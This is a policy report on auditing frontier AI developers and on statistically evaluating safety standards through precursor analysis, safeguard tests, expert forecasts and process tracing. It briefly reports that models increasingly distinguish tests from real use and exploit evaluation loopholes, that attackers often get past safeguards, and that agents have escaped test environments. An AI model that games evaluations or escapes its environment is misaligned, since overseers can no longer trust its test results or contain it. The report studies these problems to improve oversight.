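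In its list, ISEAL asks schemes to collect data on their own effects and to give the people they affect a say in their decisions, two useful things that the eight criteria leave out. Hadfield and Clark consider the second essential in AI, because a technical committee makes a political choice when it defines "fairness" or an acceptable risk. They also point out that the public has to pay to read ISO standards. They paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that existed in mid-2022.

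### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The grade does not measure safety, since an auditor could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test several versions of the model, read a limited number of internal documents and take much of what the company says on trust. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could easily miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, or a second system the company did not mention. The paper's rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

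An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months, might cost $1 million or more, and extends to the company's wider practices. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff from several departments and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can detect carelessness or a company that reports only its best results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

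At AAL-3, or high assurance, auditors stay for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. They have full access to the company's models and follow major training runs as they happen. Somebody other than the company has to pay them. They would detect most concealment, but might miss a sophisticated fraud in which the company tampered with the monitoring tools.

AAL-4, or very high assurance, applies when auditors must assume that a well-resourced company or government is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, and tamper-evident records of computing hardware would help them find even fairly small secret training runs. The paper suggests that such audits could one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

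In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic does not clearly match one level. METR pays for its own work, as AAL-3 would require, but it cannot discuss the architecture of Anthropic's models with staff, so it does not have full access.

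The levels would stop a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that its whole organisation is safe. But the levels are a proposal based on reasoning and on practice in other industries, and nobody has compared how developers behave under different levels. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they know the work well but could benefit from more of it. Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers, because the paper puts the cost of AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year, far less than Anthropic plans to spend on its work with Accenture.

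### Designs for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose three versions of a narrower check, in which an outside reviewer assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator | An accounting firm and experts in each subject |
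| What do they examine? | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| How do they judge? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of concrete controls | Against a full list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders get the details |
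| What happens after a failure? | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a concrete measure that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, a framework might promise that the company's written case for a model's safety will stay accurate after release. To keep that promise, the company might assign two people to monitor the case, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each new release. A reviewer can check these three measures far more easily than the promise.

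Writing controls in advance could also prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to decide which safeguards its rule required before it had a model ready to sell. But the company could choose controls that are easy to meet, so an outsider should check them against its original promise.

The minimalist review would probably change little, because the reviewer would see mostly the company's plans, and a bad result would neither become public nor delay anything. The comprehensive version has better access and real consequences, but the company could still choose and pay the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have an incentive to please large clients. They suggest hiring a reviewer that sells the company no other services, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

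### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Clark of Anthropic want governments to license private regulators for AI. A government would set the required result, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make biological weapons. Several private regulators would develop ways to achieve it, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the result. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments don't have the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that companies have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

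Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification to legislators, describes a voluntary scheme in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Developers who opt in to checks by licensed "independent verification organisations" would receive legal benefits. In Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the benefit is protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing a model. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes a milder benefit in an Ohio bill, under which courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

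Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knew about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them. This is a good argument for outside inspection, but not necessarily for letting developers choose among competing inspectors.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects to that choice by comparing the verifiers with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to a more lenient one. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away and too small to threaten the agency. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price.

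Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, but blame a lack of oversight. They say the agencies were shielded from liability and faced no formal government supervision, whereas Scholl says the government had certified them. Both can be broadly right, because a government can recognise an agency without checking whether its ratings are accurate. Hadfield and Clark propose measuring each private regulator's results and revoking the licences of those that do badly.

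That answer is more convincing for self-driving cars, where a government can count accidents, than for catastrophic risks. If no catastrophe happens, a lenient verifier and a strict one have the same record, so the licensing agency has to judge them by proxy measures. Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition may fail where only two or three companies make a type of AI. Frontier AI has a few more developers than that, but a verifier that lost one large client could still lose much of its income.

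Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The Gujarat trial suggests a partial solution, since auditors there could not compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. An AI scheme could likewise assign verifiers at random and reward accuracy, at least on tests that a second team can repeat.

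AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the organisation assessing the risk would lose its own money if it was wrong. Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. Insurance is also a weaker incentive for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed what the insurer can pay.

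*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes requiring developers to join a single industry body under a government supervisor. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, and a charge on computing providers would fund the body. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, the supervisor could impose one. Developers could not choose a different regulator, but the scheme would lose the variety of methods that Hadfield and Clark want, and if the body were captured, the whole industry would be affected.

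The evidence favours Scholl on who should choose the auditor, but it does not show that private auditors must fail, since Gujarat's auditors were also private firms. New legislation may provide more direct evidence. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verification organisations, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

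### Whether voluntary schemes delay binding rules or prepare them

Companies may adopt a modest voluntary standard partly to avoid a stricter law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether this could work in experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

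If the same is true of AI, a pledge that nearly all the leading developers sign could reduce the demand for regulation more than one that only a few sign, even if it requires little of them. But the experiments measured what people wanted, not which laws passed, and people may feel differently about AI than about pollution. Hadfield and Freedman cite a recent Quinnipiac poll in which nearly 70 per cent of American adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Years of voluntary pledges have evidently not satisfied the public, although demand for regulation might have been higher without them.

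In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model the interaction between companies, activists and a regulator. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay may be worthwhile if the companies really solve the problem, but it is much worse if their scheme is symbolic or fails to prevent irreversible harm.

Two other experimental studies, reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, point the opposite way. They looked at corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Announcing that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for a law requiring the change, perhaps because it persuaded people that the problem was serious enough to deserve a law. The effect depended on people's political views. These findings are compatible with the earlier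 ones, since a company's action might reduce support for a stricter law while increasing support for one that makes its competitors do the same.

AI policy also provides some evidence that voluntary schemes prepare the way for laws. Safety frameworks became legal duties in California and part of the EU's Code of Practice. In the United States, the 2023 White House commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities. Three months after the first companies signed, an executive order required some developers to report the results of such tests to the government. The commitments evidently did not prevent that order, though the same administration was behind both and may have planned the order anyway. The next administration rescinded it in January 2025.

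A voluntary standard may delay or weaken a law that copies it. California required developers to follow their own frameworks but let them decide how much risk was acceptable. Without a working model to copy, legislators might have set firmer limits, or they might have passed no law at all.

Thomas suggests starting with a voluntary body that writes testing guidelines while Congress prepares a law to make membership compulsory. A fixed end date would make the voluntary body less likely to become a permanent substitute for the law. Researchers could also test the accord's political effect fairly cheaply by describing it to a random half of a group of voters and legislative staff, then asking the whole group how much binding regulation they want. The questions would cover both a law that copies the accord and a stricter one.

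## Evaluating a standard meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened

The most important purpose of a frontier AI safety standard, whether voluntary or required by law, is to prevent catastrophes, but none have happened for evaluators to count. Their absence is some evidence that a standard works, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why counting catastrophes fails

If every developer has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any year, and catastrophes are independent across developers and years, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators conventionally rule out any value of p that would give a record with no catastrophes less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest remaining value is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

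If evaluators watch ten developers for three years and see no catastrophe, n is 30:

95 per cent upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 30 = 10 per cent per developer-year

If ten developers go three years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the risk is about 10 per cent per developer per year. At that rate, the ten would cause one catastrophe a year on average, so the three years rule out only an extreme level of danger. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take 300 years without a catastrophe among the same ten developers.

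Comparing adopters of a standard with non-adopters is harder still. Suppose the standard cuts the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, as in the imagined trial of AIUC-1. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the 5 per cent significance level, each group again needs approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 developer-years

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With five developers in each group, the study would take about 460 years. It would also need about 69 catastrophes, 46 among the non-adopters and 23 among the adopters.

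Both calculations assume independence, which is a poor assumption for AI. Developers use similar methods and copy each other's safeguards, so a trick that defeats one company's filters may defeat other companies' filters too. If the ten developers' risks rose and fell entirely together, three quiet years would count as only three observations, and the upper bound would be 63 per cent. The calculations also assume that p stays the same from year to year. But models are becoming more capable, so quiet years with weak models provide little evidence about the risk from strong ones.

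Evaluators can combine the absence of catastrophes so far with an earlier estimate of the risk, but the result then depends mostly on the earlier estimate. An evaluator who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate p at 1/32, or about 3 per cent, after 30 developer-years without a catastrophe. One who began with an estimate of 1 per cent, and gave it as much weight as 100 developer-years of evidence, would end at about 0.8 per cent.

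### Precursor events

Failures that stop short of a catastrophe are more common. Since 1979, analysts at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, have estimated how close actual failures at nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor's core.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* distinguishes two kinds of event. If something happens that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside electricity, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any accompanying equipment failures. If they find that a safety device was broken for a time, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period.

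Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. Analysts treat both failures as certain, because they happened, and use operating records to estimate the chances that the remaining safeguards would fail. If the other generator would fail 2 per cent of the time, a backup pump 5 per cent and the operators' attempt to restore power 10 per cent, and all three would have to fail, the score is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. Counting precursors is a finer measure than counting unplanned shutdowns, because the threshold excludes most shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked.

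*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes the scoring for 2024. Plant operators filed 165 event reports that year. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which 9 were precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor that no operator had filed an event report about.

Such scores can show changes in risk that a count of meltdowns would miss. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts used the precursors from 1969–79 to estimate 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980–81 the estimate was 0.16, and Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems and additional protection. Even at the earlier rate, 100 reactors running for two years would probably have had no meltdown.

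The number of precursors can still be misleading, because a few of them account for most of the risk. Hunter counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the programme's lowest ten-year total up to then, and two of them made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. A standard that prevented half of the other 72 would have cut the total risk by less than a fifth, while one that prevented either of the two major events would have cut it by about a third on average.

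A change in which events are counted can also look like a change in safety. The NRC's analysts listed 63 precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, mostly because the 1988 list left out events that scored below one in a million. Thirty of the 1987 events scored below that threshold, so without them the number fell only from 33 to 32. The programme changed its criteria and models so often that Sattison considers its reports unsuitable for judging overall trends in risk.

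Hunter finds no significant trend in the rate of precursors from 2015 to 2024 and concludes that the operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight were still effective. But the trend would also be flat if neither had any effect and the plants did not change.

AI lacks much of what makes this method work. American nuclear operators must report failures by law, and the NRC has inspectors at every plant who would notice an omission. By contrast, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Existing AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that they do not represent all the ways AI could fail.

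Evaluators also need to work out what a failure could have led to. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not reduce risk on its own, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. When an AI agent escapes from a test environment, evaluators don't have decades of operating records to help them estimate the chance that the next safeguard would also have failed. Precursor analysis also assumes that smaller failures would come before a catastrophe, but a new kind of catastrophe might have no precursors, or none that anyone recognised.

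Smaller disasters may eventually provide some evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. One or two such events would be too few to compare standards statistically, but investigators could learn a lot about which safeguards had failed.

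### Tests of safeguards

Evaluators can attack a safeguard and record how often it holds, rather than wait for it to fail. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers could still get past AI models' safeguards about half the time given ten attempts, although their success rate had been falling.

The share of attackers a safeguard stops depends heavily on how many attempts they make. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 6.7 per cent, and the safeguard would stop 93 per cent of attackers who tried once, half of those who tried ten times and 0.1 per cent of those who tried 100 times. A standard that demands "90 per cent resistance" therefore means little unless it also specifies how many attempts the testers get.

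Developers combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose 10 per cent of attacks get past a model's own training and 5 per cent get past a separate filter. If the two failures are independent, only 0.5 per cent of attacks get past both. But if the same tricks tend to work on both, and the filter misses half of the attacks that get past the training, 5 per cent get past both, ten times as many. Evaluators should therefore test the safeguards together as well as separately.

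These tests assume that the testers resemble real attackers and that the model behaves the same way under test as in use. The second assumption has become less reliable. The latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore pass a test without being safer.

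Even a realistic test of a model does not show how much harm people could do with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a laboratory trial that came closer to measuring this. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed all three, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

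The difference was not statistically significant, and the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and today's models are far more capable. But the design would suit evaluating a safety standard. One group could use a model with the required safeguards, and another could use the same model without them. The difference in their success rates would estimate how much the safeguards prevent, at least for the tasks tested.

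### Costly decisions

When a developer gives up revenue or time to meet a standard, evaluators have some evidence that the standard matters to it, assuming the developer would not have done the same without the standard. Using the decision as a proxy for safety also requires assuming that it reduced risk.

Even if the first assumption holds, the second may not. A developer might install expensive filters purely because of its safety framework, but on a model that could not have helped an attacker much. If the Active Site result was right for 2025 models, filters against biological misuse may have prevented little harm then, although developers had good reason to want them working before stronger models arrived.

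Evaluators also need to count the times a developer refused to take a burdensome step that the standard called for. Even if a developer took such steps nine times out of ten, most of the risk may have remained if the exception was the release of its most dangerous model. The most burdensome steps are also the most likely to test whether a company means to keep its promises.

### Structured expert estimates

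When nobody can measure a risk directly, evaluators can ask experts for probabilities. The usual structured approach is the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), later versions also give more weight to experts who have performed well before. Anonymity reduces the influence of the most senior expert, and exchanging reasons removes disagreements caused by reading the question differently.

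The experts have more evidence about some risks than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where panels can consult decades of incident records, with biological attacks, where they have to reason about events that have not occurred.

Experts can estimate the effect of safeguards by giving the probability of a catastrophe with them and without them. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this with 46 experts in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median estimates for 2028.

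| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But the package includes a legal duty on DNA suppliers, so the estimate does not show how much AI developers could achieve by following a voluntary standard.

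*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 was 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and about 12 per cent if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have imagined different measures. The difference is therefore an estimate of what mitigation in general might do, and can't be attributed to any single standard.

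Readers can also misuse the individual probabilities by combining them as if the risks were independent. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which would then imply at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the risks are probably correlated, and they describe their figures as expert beliefs rather than real-world frequencies.

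Some such beliefs can now be checked. Most participants in the 2025 epidemic study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on the Active Site trial. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists predicted 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on other subjects, came closer with 16 per cent. This is a single trial with small panels, but it suggests including skilled forecasters as well as specialists, and testing both on questions whose answers will soon be known.

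### From fewer precursors to less risk

Evaluators can combine these kinds of evidence in a chain. In its simplest form:

yearly risk = precursors per year × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

Incident reports help to estimate the first factor, the number of precursors, while tests and expert judgement help with the second. Halving the number of precursors halves the risk only if the second factor stays the same. The table uses invented numbers to show how the reduction in risk can shrink or disappear.

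| What happens | Precursors a year | Chance that remaining safeguards fail | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 4 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Precursors halve and nothing else changes | 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Precursors halve, but the company relaxes its other safeguards | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| The standard prevents only minor precursors | 2 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Precursors per task halve, but the company runs twice as many tasks | 4 | 0.5% | 2% |

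In the third row, a false sense of security cancels the gain. Managers who see fewer alarms may cut the team that responds to them, or customers may stop checking the work of a certified agent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises a similar concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create false confidence.

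The problem in the fourth row can arise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose three of the four original precursors each had a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe and the fourth had a 1.7 per cent chance. A standard that prevented two of the minor ones would halve the count but cut the risk by only a tenth. The NRC's 74 precursors had the same problem, and scoring each event by its severity largely solves it.

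An evaluator can check for weakened safeguards by staging harmless precursors. For example, a tester could have an agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action, without warning the staff who monitor it, and record whether they notice and how long they take. If the staff catch 95 per cent of staged events before the company adopts a standard and 80 per cent a year later, the share they miss has risen from 5 to 20 per cent. The number of real precursors would then have to fall by three-quarters to keep the risk from rising.

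Faster deployment, as in the last row, is harder to attribute to a standard because companies expand for many reasons. The evaluator could look for evidence that a certificate or a good audit persuaded managers, customers or regulators to approve uses they had previously refused. Wider use is not necessarily bad, since it also brings benefits, but those benefits do not reduce the risk.

A standard might also make governments more relaxed about rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance, the overall risk is 4.4 per cent. A standard that halved the risk in both cases would have to raise the chance of rapid progress to 85 per cent to cancel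 its own benefit. One voluntary standard is unlikely to do that, though a smaller increase could still cancel part of the benefit.

### What happens when companies are judged by a proxy

A proxy is most reliable when nobody has a reason to influence it. Once customers, regulators or the public judge companies by a number, the companies have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A developer might train its model on a published safety test, or classify incidents as minor to keep them out of the count. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because staff who work towards a target naturally concentrate on what it measures.

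Evaluators can look for this decay by keeping a second measure that the company gets no credit for. If a model's resistance to a published set of attacks rises from 70 to 95 per cent, and its resistance to a secret set from 70 to 90 per cent, most of the improvement is probably real. If resistance to the secret set rises only to 73 per cent, the company has mainly learned to block the published attacks. The secret attacks must be as difficult as the published ones, and the tester must replace them once the developer has seen them.

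Another problem with incident counts is that better monitoring raises them. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year and records 20. A standard then reduces the true number to 60, but with better monitoring the developer records half of them. Recorded incidents rise from 20 to 30, although actual incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. Judging companies on their records alone would therefore reward them for monitoring less.

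Evaluators could estimate what share of its incidents a company notices by adapting a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They need two lists of incidents, one from the company and another from outsiders, such as customers and security researchers. If the lists are independent, the estimate is the share of the outsiders' incidents that also appears on the company's list.

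| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's list | 20 | 30 |
| On the outsiders' list | 20 | 12 |
| On both lists | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 | 30 × 12 ÷ 6 = 60 |

The two lists will rarely be fully independent. Everybody notices spectacular incidents, so these appear on both lists and make the estimated total too low. Outsiders cannot see incidents inside a developer's own systems, so an embedded evaluator would have to compile the second list there. Even so, whether the estimate rises or falls is more informative than the company's own count, provided the definition of an incident stays the same.

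### Finding out why a developer acted

With only a handful of developers, evaluators have to rely heavily on process tracing, which becomes more exact if they write down how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation of a decision. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the standard caused the decision ÷ probability of the evidence if it did not)

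Suppose a developer disconnects its internal AI agents from the internet for a month after a security alert and says that a voluntary standard required this. An evaluator begins with a 30 per cent probability that the company would have left the agents connected without the standard. The odds that the standard caused the decision are therefore 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. The next table covers four pieces of evidence, with invented probabilities.

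| Evidence | Probability if the standard caused it | Probability if it did not | Ratio | Updated probability that it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order from that day cites the standard's threshold | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 72% |
| Letters from that week contain no demand from an insurer or regulator | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 84% |
| A press release credits the standard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 84% |
| The company did the same after a similar alert before it adopted the standard | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 56% |

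The press release changes nothing, but the earlier disconnection matters because it suggests that the company already had this habit. An evaluator who read only the order and the letters would have been far too confident.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Together the four pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 3, so an evaluator who began at 10 per cent would end at 25 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent at 75 per cent. Publishing the table lets critics replace any number they dispute. They should also check that the evaluator has not counted the same evidence twice. If the order and a later memo come from the same manager, who wanted to make the standard look important, the memo adds little evidence.

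If a standard caused a decision, somebody should have mentioned it in the emails and minutes from that time. If an evaluator with full access to those records finds no mention, the standard is much less likely to have been the cause. The lack of a mention is weaker evidence when the company chose which documents to hand over, and so is a document that credits the standard.

Contribution analysis applies the same thinking to the whole outcome chain. The evaluator sets out how the standard should lead to safer systems, gathers evidence for each step, lists the other influences, and examines the step with the weakest support most closely. The method suits standards that work together with laws, customers and internal pressure, because the evaluator assesses whether the standard was a necessary part of the combined cause, even if it could not have produced the result alone.

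Suppose six developers adopt a standard requiring outsiders to attack their models before release. All six hold the tests, four learn of a serious fault they had not known about, three change their models, and repeat tests confirm that the change worked for two. The standard can have made at most two developers' models safer through these tests. If process tracing then gives a 75 per cent probability that one of those developers would not have found and fixed the fault without the standard, and 60 per cent for the other, the expected number of developers whose models the standard made safer is 1.35. The analysis also shows where to improve the standard, since one developer ignored a known fault and another's repair failed.

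Both methods can establish fairly well that a standard led a company to repair a particular safeguard, but neither measures how much the repair reduced catastrophic risk. The evaluator needs tests or expert estimates to judge that.

### The dispute over false precision

Sceptics can fairly object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

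Forecasters disagree very widely. In a Forecasting Research Institute study with 22 participants, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Before they learned the result of the Active Site trial, the middle half of its forecasters gave probabilities from 0.005 to 1 per cent for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, a 200-fold range that reporting only the median of 0.3 per cent would hide.

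Errors also multiply when a risk estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. If each of these four estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could typically be off by a factor of 9 if the errors were independent, and by a factor of 81 if they all went in the same direction. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions for now.

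The main reply is that developers and governments have to decide anyway. A company that releases a model has accepted its risk, whether or not anyone has quantified it. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which they cannot do if one person calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "high".

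The objection is strongest against absolute claims, such as a claim that a standard has brought the yearly risk below 0.1 per cent. Comparing standards requires less precision. Someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent and someone who believes it is 0.12 per cent will disagree about how much to spend on reducing it, but they could still agree that one standard would cut it by half and another by a tenth. If the two standards cost the same, both should prefer the first.

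Some decisions also need only a rough estimate of how much a standard reduces risk. Suppose a standard costs the industry $200 million a year and the catastrophe it addresses would cause $100 billion in damage. Counting only money, the standard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. The evaluator can then ask whether plausible estimates of the reduction fall mostly above or below that figure. If they fall on both sides, the evaluator should say so and identify the measurement that would narrow the range most.

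Better measurements can help evaluators estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. After the forecasters learned the results of the Active Site trial and saw each other's estimates, their forecasts of outbreak risk became noticeably closer. Some forecasters may simply have moved towards the group, so the agreement does not prove that they became more accurate. Evaluators can separate the two effects by showing some forecasters only the trial's results and others only their colleagues' estimates, then scoring both groups' predictions of the next trial.
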